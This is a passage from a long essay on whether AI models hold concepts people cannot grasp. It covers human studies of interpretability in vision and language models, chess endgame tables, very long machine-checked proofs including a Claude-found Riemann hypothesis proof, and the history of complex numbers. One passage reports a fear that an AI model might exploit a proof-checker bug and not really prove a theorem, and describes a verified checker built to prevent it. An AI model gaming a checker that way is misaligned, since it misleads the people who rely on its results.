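where W is the fixed multiplication that turns the last layer's activity into a score for every token. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity makes the model more disposed to say, either immediately or later on.

This calculation gives each word its own direction in the model's activity. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation. The rest can still include things people have words for, as an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When its task was to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top-scoring words. When its task was to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared among them at three places in the same passage. The model used the distinction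 in both tasks but was ready to name it only in the second, although any student of grammar could have named it in both.

The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends it to phrases by proposing candidates and comparing a direction for each one with the model's activity. A phrase can be more precise than a word, but both methods find only concepts that already have a name.

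### Whether researchers find only what they look for

Pierucci and colleagues argue that this limit affects the whole field. A network could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep reporting concepts that people already have, such as refusal, sentiment and deception. They compare this to a question attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi: why, in such a large universe, has nobody seen signs of extraterrestrials? They answer that researchers have mostly searched where they expected to find familiar concepts. Besides probes, researchers use methods that compare a network with a fixed list of concepts or start from pairs of texts that differ in a chosen trait. Even with sparse autoencoders, researchers commonly judge features by whether they can label them.

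The argument is a good reason not to treat published examples as a fair sample. It is not evidence that alien concepts exist, because a biased search would produce familiar results whether or not there was anything else to find. The bias is also incomplete, since unfamiliar candidates turn up when researchers report everything they find. Sparse autoencoders regularly produce features that nobody can label, and in the comparison of 162 image networks, people could not classify most of the least shared dimensions. Researchers lack a way to tell whether these are alien concepts, noise, or mixtures of ordinary features.

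### Identifying a feature before interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers first identify a feature by where it is in the network, when it is active, and what happens when they change it, and only later ask what it means. A feature would be a good candidate for an alien concept if researchers could find it reliably in many different texts, changing it affected the model's computation or behaviour, and attempts to label it gave poor or inconsistent results even though the feature itself was stable.

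The second condition needs careful controls, because almost any large change to a network's activity will have some effect. Researchers would compare the candidate with random directions of the same strength. They would also have to choose how to switch it off, since setting its activity to zero may not mean that the concept is absent. They would then test its effects on new data, because anyone who searches through enough features will find a few that seem to have remarkable effects by chance.

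A feature could meet all three conditions and still be easy to understand. Pierucci and colleagues imagine one that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to both contain the letter "a". Nobody would think to look for it, but one sentence describes it completely. The imaginary feature for choices that will soon close would also have met the conditions while researchers kept labelling it "deadlines" or "cooking". Pierucci and colleagues accept that a feature with a clear effect may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. All their examples of alien features are hypothetical.

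The third condition therefore needs to be stricter. A stronger candidate would keep its effects when researchers tried to split it into simpler parts, and people would still be unable to explain it after studying many examples, including near misses chosen to correct their mistakes.

Researchers could test the argument about biased searches by choosing features at random, without looking at their labels, from those with a clear effect on a model's behaviour. They would then try to explain every one and check the explanations against new inputs and interventions. If nearly all the features were understandable, the familiar results in published work would owe little to the way people had searched. If 1 per cent of the features that matter could not be explained, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. Explaining all 300 would therefore be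 good evidence that the true share was below 1 per cent.

Such a result would apply only to features that the sampling method could find, and a model might use a rare but important concept that a sample of 300 would probably miss. If better labelling methods steadily reduced the number of unexplained features, that would also count against the argument. The case for alien concepts would become much stronger if the same features remained unexplained as the methods improved and also appeared in separately trained models.

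## Testing how well people understand a learned feature

Language models now write and score most labels, so a label can score well without anyone understanding the feature. To test people, experimenters show them what activates part of a network and then ask them about new cases. Most of these experiments use image networks, because people can take in a set of photographs in seconds.

### The two-choice experiment

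Most later studies build on a task from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They tested units of InceptionV1, each a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. A participant sees nine images on one side of a screen that activate a unit strongly, and nine on the other side that activate it weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit more. For example, the choice is easy if all the strongly activating images contain stripes and only one of the new photographs does.

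Someone who guesses every time will get half the answers right. If a person knows the answer in a fraction k of cases and guesses in the rest, her expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/2

Someone who knew the answer half the time and guessed the rest would therefore score 75 per cent, and someone who knew it 84 per cent of the time would score 92 per cent.

Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthetic images help people understand a unit. A computer makes these images by repeatedly adjusting an image to activate the unit more. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, those with experience of image networks did no better than those without.

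### Nine vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

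People scored about 80 per cent on every network when the examples were photographs. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest designs were slightly harder.

If the rising part of Olah's curve held for these networks, the stronger ones should have been easier to interpret, at least up to about human level. The networks' accuracy at naming objects ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but people's scores hardly changed. This is much better evidence than Hubinger's single comparison of InceptionV1 with AlexNet, but it doesn't test that comparison. The nine networks didn't include AlexNet, and InceptionV1 was the oldest and smallest of them, so interpretability could have risen from AlexNet to InceptionV1 and then levelled off. Zimmermann and colleagues also designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so they could have missed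 a smaller increase.

The scores also overstate how well people understood the units. The strongly activating images, both the examples and the new photographs, came from roughly the top 200 in a collection of more than a million. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with new photographs from around the 99th percentile, where about one image in a hundred activates the unit more strongly. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. People had recognised what the most extreme images had in common, but they could infer much less from this about the rest of the unit's activity. The researcher who labelled a feature "deadlines" from its top twenty passages made a similar mistake.

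### Replacing the human raters

Testing every unit of a large network with people would be very expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaces the participants with a program. The program compares each new photograph with the two sets of examples, using a similarity measure fitted to human judgments, and bases its choice on the results. Its average scores for the networks in the earlier study correlated at 0.98 with people's. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The researchers then used the program to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted.

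They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet was the most interpretable on this measure, and networks that were better at naming objects tended to score lower, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6.

The researchers also followed one network through its training. Its score rose steeply during the first pass through the training images, then declined as its accuracy improved. They suggest the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaced them with more complex ones. The rise and fall looks a little like Olah's curve, but the fall began early in training, so it doesn't seem to have come from concepts more advanced than people's.

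The program checks only whether images look alike. It would give a low score to a concept whose examples look very different, even if a person could learn that concept from a one-sentence explanation.

### Neurons, dictionaries and answers by elimination

The nine-network study tested the networks' own units, each of which may mix several ordinary features. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether directions from a learned dictionary are easier to understand. The study recruited 481 people and compared neurons with matching dictionary directions in two older networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. People scored 85.1 per cent on ResNet50's dictionary directions and 76.2 per cent on its neurons. For VGG16, the scores were 81.5 and 77.1 per cent.

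The two networks were about equally interpretable when people judged neurons. With dictionary directions, ResNet50, which is slightly better at naming objects, was more interpretable. Comparing neurons can therefore hide a gain in interpretability if the more capable network represents more features per neuron. This result gives some support to the idea that interpretability rises with capability, but it comes from only two networks. Sparse autoencoders also showed no systematic advantage on the automated score in a first test on image networks.

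Another problem is that people can answer correctly without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new photographs does too, a participant can rule that one out and choose the other. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should have scored 50 per cent, the result expected from guessing, but they scored 60 per cent on a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

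In the nine-network study, people scored 83 per cent on the ResNet and 80 per cent on the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the transformer is more interpretable, because people beat its baseline by 27 points and the ResNet's by 23. But the ResNet's higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. If we assume that people either know the answer or fall back on elimination, they knew it about 57 per cent of the time for both networks. A difference of a few points on this task is therefore very weak evidence that one network is more interpretable than another.

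Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong option. In one, participants study examples of a feature and then click where they expect it to be active in a new photograph. Clicking on a spot with average activity scores 50, and clicking on the most active spot scores 100. In the other task, they describe the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

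A standard network trained on labelled photographs scored 86 on the clicking task. Four general-purpose networks of similar size, trained without those labels, scored between 71 and 80. People also agreed more on how to describe the standard network's features. Colin and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose networks may have "superhuman" features that suit the task but make little sense to people.

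Their other results point to a simpler explanation, which is that features are clearer when they are active in small, well-defined areas. Across networks, the correlation between clarity and this kind of localized activity was 0.91. People have less to point at when a feature responds to a whole scene, but the feature could still represent something as ordinary as being indoors.

Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability is unrelated to capability, but they compared only six networks. On two of their three measures of capability, all the correlations with interpretability were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but with six networks even a strong relationship could easily fail to reach significance. These results can't rule out a substantial fall in interpretability as networks become more capable.

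### Features of language models

Experiments on language models are smaller, partly because reading passages takes longer than looking at photographs. Colin and colleagues describe an early comparison by Bricken and colleagues, in which one author rated 162 neurons and dictionary features and found the dictionary features much easier to interpret. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that human raters saw little difference between three types of sparse autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

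Ratings like these record whether a feature seems to make sense. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this more directly with an odd-one-out task. Raters saw five short passages, four of which activated a feature, and had to find the one that didn't. Paulo and Belrose were the raters, and they judged 56 features from a very small language model.

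The raters were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Someone who knew the answer about 56 per cent of the time and otherwise guessed among the five options would get the same score. Accuracy was over 80 per cent for a third of the features and below 30 per cent for about one in seven. The raters did better on passages that activated the feature most strongly, as people did with images.

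Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its scores for the features correlated at 0.85 with the human scores, and the people mostly did better. If some of the small model's features followed patterns too complicated for people, a capable language model might have spotted some of them, but there was little sign that Claude did. This is mildly reassuring, but a very small model is unlikely to have such features, and today's language models are much better at finding patterns than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was.

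People can also do well with a written explanation instead of examples. For *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a machine-written explanation and chose which of two passages activated it. The other passage was similar in meaning but didn't activate the feature, so an explanation that was too broad would often fail to distinguish them. With explanations from the best method, people averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, or 87 per cent.

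### Predicting the effect of a change

A person who understands a unit should also know which part of an image activates it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues made two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and asked participants which one activated the unit more strongly.

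People who saw no examples of what activates the unit were right 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the answer often depends on whether the main object is covered. With examples, they were right 66 to 68 per cent of the time, whichever kind of images they saw. Even the two authors who took the test scored at most 73 per cent.

The useful figure here is the improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as

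P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

By that measure, the examples added only 6 to 8 percentage points. Reporting 67 per cent without the comparison would have made them look more than twice as useful.

Other researchers test explanations of a whole model's behaviour. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question. If the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the related one might be about a sports car. Participants had to predict GPT-4's answer to the related question, even if they thought it would be wrong. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The explanations made their predictions more accurate.

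Being able to predict a model's answers is useful to anyone who relies on it, but it doesn't show that they understand how the model works. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition by the method taught in schools. Someone who believed that explanation would correctly predict most of its answers but be wrong about how it got them.

Because human studies are slow, researchers increasingly use language models as test subjects. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra made two-choice judgments on 5,000 pairs of images for each combination of network and dataset. A language model can bypass the explanation, as the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns, for instance by answering from prior knowledge. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 31 percentage points but a stronger one's by only about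 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them.

Substituting language models for people is especially risky in research on alien concepts. If a model could grasp a concept that people can't, its high score would make the concept look easy to understand.

### Feeling that one understands

Some studies ask people whether a feature makes sense. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at images that illustrated each feature and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". This method is quick, but people can be confident that they understand a feature when they don't.

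In Colin and colleagues' study of general-purpose networks, participants rated their confidence in each description they wrote. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score of the six networks on the clicking task, and participants' descriptions of its features agreed least. A researcher who relied on confidence alone would have concluded that DINOv2's features were the easiest to understand.

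In the nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's more confident answers were usually more accurate when the examples were photographs, but with synthetic images this held for two networks at most. A fluent explanation can also be misleading. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested explanations on a language model that had to predict another model's answers, and found that rewriting them in more fluent prose didn't necessarily help. Plain statements built from a template and the most relevant sentences were more useful.

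### What a few minutes can show

Most of these experiments test only whether people can predict when a feature will be active, but the written descriptions also test whether people can name it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) combined the two by asking people to name image features and then predict how active each would be in 16 parts of new images. Participants took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features, one for bare branches and one for water.

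In the experiment with covered photographs, people predict how a change to the image affects the unit. To test whether people understand what a feature does, researchers would have to change the feature and ask people to predict the network's output. The two-choice tasks also leave the examples on the screen, so they don't test whether people could use the concept later without them.

The most serious limitation is how little time people had with each unit. In the study of neurons and dictionaries, each participant had 9 practice trials, 40 real ones and 5 attention checks in 10 to 13 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per trial. Every real trial was about a different unit. In the nine-network study, people learned after each answer whether they were right, but they couldn't use the correction to understand the unit better because they never saw it again.

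A low score on such a test doesn't show whether people can't learn the concept or would just need a year to learn it. Trainee radiologists would also do badly if they had only 15 seconds to study nine X-rays. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters some concepts extracted from AlphaZero.

A better experiment would give people the same few features for weeks. They would practise on new cases, including near misses, and have their mistakes corrected. They would then sort further cases without any examples in view. If their accuracy was still rising at the end, the concept would be hard to learn but probably within human reach. If it levelled off well below the network's accuracy, the researchers could try other explanations, tools and teachers. Continued failure would strengthen the case that the concept is beyond human reach.

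## Chess endgame tables and machine proofs that no one can take in whole

Chess players have come close to running that longer experiment. In the 1980s John Roycroft, an English authority on chess endings, spent months trying to learn one ending from a computer's complete record of it. The record came from exhaustive calculation, not a neural network, so he knew it was correct and could not be improved, but it was uncertain whether a person could learn it.

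### Building an endgame table

An endgame table covers every position with a few given pieces, such as a king and two bishops against a king and a knight. A computer builds it backwards from checkmate. It lists all the positions and marks those where Black is checkmated as losses for Black in 0 moves. It then marks the positions from which White can reach one of these in a single move as wins for White in 1. Next it marks positions where every Black move leads to a White win as losses for Black. Each pass extends the marks one move further from checkmate. If a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in a smaller table it has already built. When a pass adds no new marks, White can't force a win from any of the remaining positions.

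A player who has the table looks up each position she could move to and picks the winning one with the fewest moves left. She never makes a mistake, but the table gives her only results and move counts. If one bishop move wins in 41 and another only draws, the table doesn't explain why or describe a plan, such as driving the king out of a corner.

The tables for up to seven pieces, including the kings, cover about 424 trillion positions. Moscow State University's Lomonosov tables, from 2012, give the number of moves to mate and take up 140 terabytes. The Syzygy tables, whose seven-piece set dates from 2018, take up only about 17 terabytes because they store less about each position. The longest win in the Lomonosov tables takes 549 moves. In 2021, while searching some eight-piece endings, Marc Bourzutschky found a position in which the stronger side needs 584 moves just to reach a simpler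 winning position.

Strong players can't follow such wins. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé compared the moves of an earlier record, a 243-move win, to "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but you don't understand one word".

### Two bishops against a knight

For more than a century, players thought that a knight could usually draw against two bishops. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner with its king close by, and they judged it a draw. In 1983 Ken Thompson computed the whole ending, which has about 27 million positions with the bishops on opposite colours, counting mirror images once. He found that White, with the bishops, wins unless Black can save the game at once, but may need 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate. White can always break up the Kling and Horwitz defence, though Black can often set it up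 again for a time in another corner.

Roycroft studied this ending at the Turing Institute in Glasgow. He could look up any position in the database, and he tested himself by trying to win against its best defence. He improved, but his mastery remained patchy, and he did not find a complete method that another player could follow.

He was only one learner, so his difficulties don't prove that the ending is beyond human reach. The database also corrected all his mistakes without explaining them, so he had to find the reasons himself, if any were short enough to state. Chess grandmasters had better material when they learned concepts from AlphaZero, because researchers had already picked out the concepts and chosen positions to illustrate them. John Nunn, a grandmaster who trained as a mathematician, later used databases to write three books of advice on endings, so people can extract at least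 some usable ideas from the databases.

A slower win would also do, if the player could remember the method and the rules gave her time. Normally either player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, though the international chess federation extended the limit for the two-bishop ending and a few others until 1992. A simplified method for the two bishops might therefore lead to a win but take longer than the rules allow.

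### The human window

Michie thought that people can use a concept only if it is small enough to remember and needs little enough calculation that they can apply it in their heads. He called the range of concepts within both limits the human window.

The ending of king and pawn against king is a simple example. With the pawn on one of 24 squares (the other half of the board is a mirror image), each king on one of 64, and either side to move, a full table has 24 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 196,608 entries. Using the table takes almost no calculation but far too much memory. A program that stored only the rules of chess would need very little memory, but it might have to look 28 moves ahead. A club player uses a few rules about where her king should stand relative to the pawn, and calculates a few moves when those rules aren't enough.

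People can sometimes make a machine's knowledge understandable by reorganising it. Ross Quinlan had a program learn a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, for an ending of rook against knight. The tree classified positions correctly but made no sense to chess experts. Alen Shapiro then tried another approach on an ending of rook against pawn. A chess expert broke the problem into smaller questions that players would recognise, and the program learned a small tree for each. These trees were also correct, and players could read them. Quinlan's tree was unreadable partly because of how the program had arranged the knowledge. Nobody has found a similarly readable arrangement for two bishops against a knight, and there may not be one.

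### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians met the same problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. They showed that if any maps needed five colours, the smallest would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map, because a four-colouring of a certain smaller map could be extended to the whole. So no map needs five colours. The plan of the proof is easy to follow, but the computation took more than 1,000 hours and nobody could repeat it by hand.

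The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had accepted a new kind of evidence. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that one person can take it in and check it as a whole. No one had surveyed the four-color proof, so belief in the theorem depended partly on an experiment with a machine.

Mathematicians have since made such experiments much more reliable by writing formal proofs. A computer checks these proofs down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof, but it is no more surveyable than before. The proof isn't strange, since each case is an ordinary colouring puzzle, but it has too many cases for a person to take in.

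A proof from 2016 has far more cases and gives less insight. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They found that we can do this for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The number 7,825 is the largest in seven such triples, including those with 625 and 7,800, and with 5,180 and 5,865. Every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 makes the two smaller numbers both red in one of these triples and both blue in another, so 7,825 can be neither colour.

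There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, so the program had to rule out huge groups of them at once. Its proof takes up 200 terabytes. Each step is elementary, but like the endgame tables, the proof doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In both of these proofs, people had devised the plan and left the cases to a computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and nobody could yet explain its main ideas. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no accompanying paper.

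Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis is about how far the prime numbers can stray from their average pattern. The size of the deviation depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some zeros that are easy to describe, each zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave grows roughly like x^σ, where σ measures the zero's position. The hypothesis states that σ is always 1/2 for these zeros. When x is a trillion, the wave from a zero with σ = 1/2 would be on the scale of a million, and one with σ = 3/4 would be on the scale of a billion.

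The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Number theorists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

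Joachim Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, so some people feared that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. He had just written a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the communities used it here.

So people can be confident of the theorem if they understand its statement and have good reason to trust the checkers, which takes much less reading than the full proof. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading a line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years.

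A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a claimed 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Neal McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), about 90 people and their coding agents went through it and found that it depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

### What mathematicians understand so far

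On the day of the release, Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

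Mathematicians know roughly how the argument fits together. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides it into 14 components. The hard part is showing that certain weighted sums over the primes do not exceed their expected value by much more than √x at any point x in very long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to a million. The proof then shows that a zero with σ above 1/2 would contradict this estimate. Because the zeta function is symmetric, every zero below 1/2 would have a partner above it, so neither kind can exist.

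The last two steps use well-understood mathematics, so most of the mystery is in the estimate. Its tools include theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Number theorists have used theta lifts for decades, but this proof chains together about √x of them, or about 1,000 when x is a million. That chain is a better candidate for a strange idea than the number of lines of code.

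Michael Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide, with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. This is useful progress because mathematicians can now study each statement separately. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account in which Jimmie Adriazola identifies the steps he takes on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for Thorne's talk on the proof.

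The proof may also be hard to read because it is so broad. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, had Claude sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields. The sorting was crude, since it relied on the names of files and the results in them. But a specialist in two or three of those fields would find most of the proof unfamiliar, even if every part were standard in its own field.

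In March, Tao expected that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. A new connection seems more likely, and people have learned many such connections before.

### Telling long proofs from strange ones

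Most of the 17 million lines turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 220 times shorter. At one line every five seconds, a person could read it in under two weeks. Checks by Rubinstein and Sutherland confirmed the proof. Frank Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge had already bet that most of the original proof was unnecessary. He estimated that a written version would take about 60,000 pages and said his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

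The shortest version isn't the easiest to read, however. Sernau's team also released a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a good control because people understood its proof long before a machine wrote it out. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to turn a simplified version of that proof into 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

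The Lean version is so long partly because a formal proof has to include steps that human readers would skip. Wiles could also cite centuries of published mathematics, only a small part of which existed in Lean. Some of the code was untidy, and about 7 per cent of the lines, excluding boilerplate, came from early attempts that had failed. A proof that people understand can take up 13 million lines, so the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are very weak evidence that it contains ideas people can't understand.

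Even a short proof can be strange. Suppose a model settled a famous problem in five pages by constructing an unexpected counterexample. Any specialist could check the whole argument, but might still have no idea why anyone would have tried that construction.

Whether mathematicians can reuse a proof's ideas is therefore a better test of understanding than the proof's length. Someone who had grasped the Riemann proof's main estimate could predict which steps would fail for a different function, and could repair some of them. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related functions within ten days of the release, assuming three published theorems. This is good evidence that the ideas apply elsewhere, but weaker evidence that any person understands them, because the company may have relied heavily on AI.

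### Proof digestion

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof nobody understands should not count as a proof. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. On that definition, a formal proof could start to count as a proof when someone explained it well, even though its logic had not changed. It seems clearer to treat correctness and understanding as separate achievements.

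In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) divides work on a problem into five stages. Someone has to generate a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to accept it and use it in their own work, and eventually the result should become part of the standard theory that students learn. Tao calls the last stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable, because it gives a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof".

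In the past these stages tended to advance together, because a person who found a proof usually understood it and could teach it. AI has made proofs abundant, and Tao expects them to accumulate faster than people can explain or absorb them. He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", meaning explaining, refereeing, publishing and canonicalizing results. He suggests that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. In his view, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

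Tao thinks AI tools are still uneven at exposition, since they often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new ones. He also warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows some of that difficulty, in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers learn where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy may be pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

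An explanation may also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. They found that the Lean proof did not match the written proof that accompanied it. Anyone who learns the Riemann proof from an AI-written guide therefore needs to check the guide against the code, at least at the most important steps.

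### Understanding as compression

Zador suggests why a verified proof can leave people dissatisfied. He argues that the feeling of understanding comes from compression, when a theory is small enough to work through in one's head. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line and accounts for both a falling apple and the moon's orbit. A theory too big for anyone to work through mentally might predict just as well without giving people that feeling.

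This fits the minimum description length principle, but a short description is not enough for understanding. The rules of chess and the instructions for working backwards from checkmate fit on a few pages, and a computer can rebuild every endgame table from them. Yet Roycroft knew the rules and still couldn't master two bishops against a knight. Similarly, Heule and colleagues produced a 68-gigabyte file from which a computer can reconstruct their 200-terabyte proof, but the file is no easier to understand, even though it is nearly 3,000 times smaller.

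The words "run in your head" in Zador's phrase limit both length and calculation, the two sides of Michie's window. The rules of chess are short enough to remember, but working out the right bishop move from them takes far too much calculation. A useful explanation has to lie somewhere between the rules and the table.

The Riemann proof gives people more to work with than an endgame table does. A table entry is only a result, but a formal proof contains a huge number of exactly stated intermediate theorems that mathematicians can study, simplify and perhaps recognise. Rubinstein's 13 statements are an early attempt to choose the ones that matter. If mathematicians prove them one by one in terms they already use, the proof will have been long and broad but not alien. If years of work leave one estimate that every checker accepts but nobody can explain or adapt, that estimate would be a much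 better candidate for an alien idea than the 17 million lines as a whole.

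## How people came to grasp counterintuitive scientific ideas

People have often used ideas for years without being able to explain them, and later came to understand some of them well. If that is usual, people may need only time to understand the unexplained estimate in the Riemann proof, or a strange concept inside a network. Complex numbers and quantum mechanics are two well-documented cases, and people now understand complex numbers much better than quantum mechanics.

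### Complex numbers

In 1545 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Cardano set the problem of dividing 10 into two parts whose product is 40. No two ordinary numbers work, because the product is never more than 25. Cardano's method still gave an answer, 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15, even though no ordinary number has a negative square. Cardano called the result "as subtle as it is useless" (quoted in Kleiner, 1988, *Thinking the Unthinkable*).

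Cubic equations made such numbers harder to dismiss. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has an ordinary solution, x = 4, but Cardano's formula gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

About thirty years later, the engineer Rafael Bombelli guessed that the two cube roots were 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. Multiplying them out by the usual rules of algebra confirms the guess, and when they are added, the √−1 terms cancel and leave 4. Merino (2006), in *A Short History of Complex Numbers*, quotes Bombelli's admission that the argument had at first seemed to him to rest "more on sophism than on truth". He did not know what √−1 was, but he could check the answer another way.

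Mathematicians used these numbers for the next two centuries without agreeing on what they meant. Leibniz and Johann Bernoulli used them in calculus, Lambert in map-making, and d'Alembert in the study of fluids. Mathematicians also made mistakes with them. In a textbook from the 1760s, Leonhard Euler gave 2 as a possible value of √−1 × √−4, whereas Bombelli's rules give −2. In 1825, Carl Friedrich Gauss still found the true nature of these numbers elusive.

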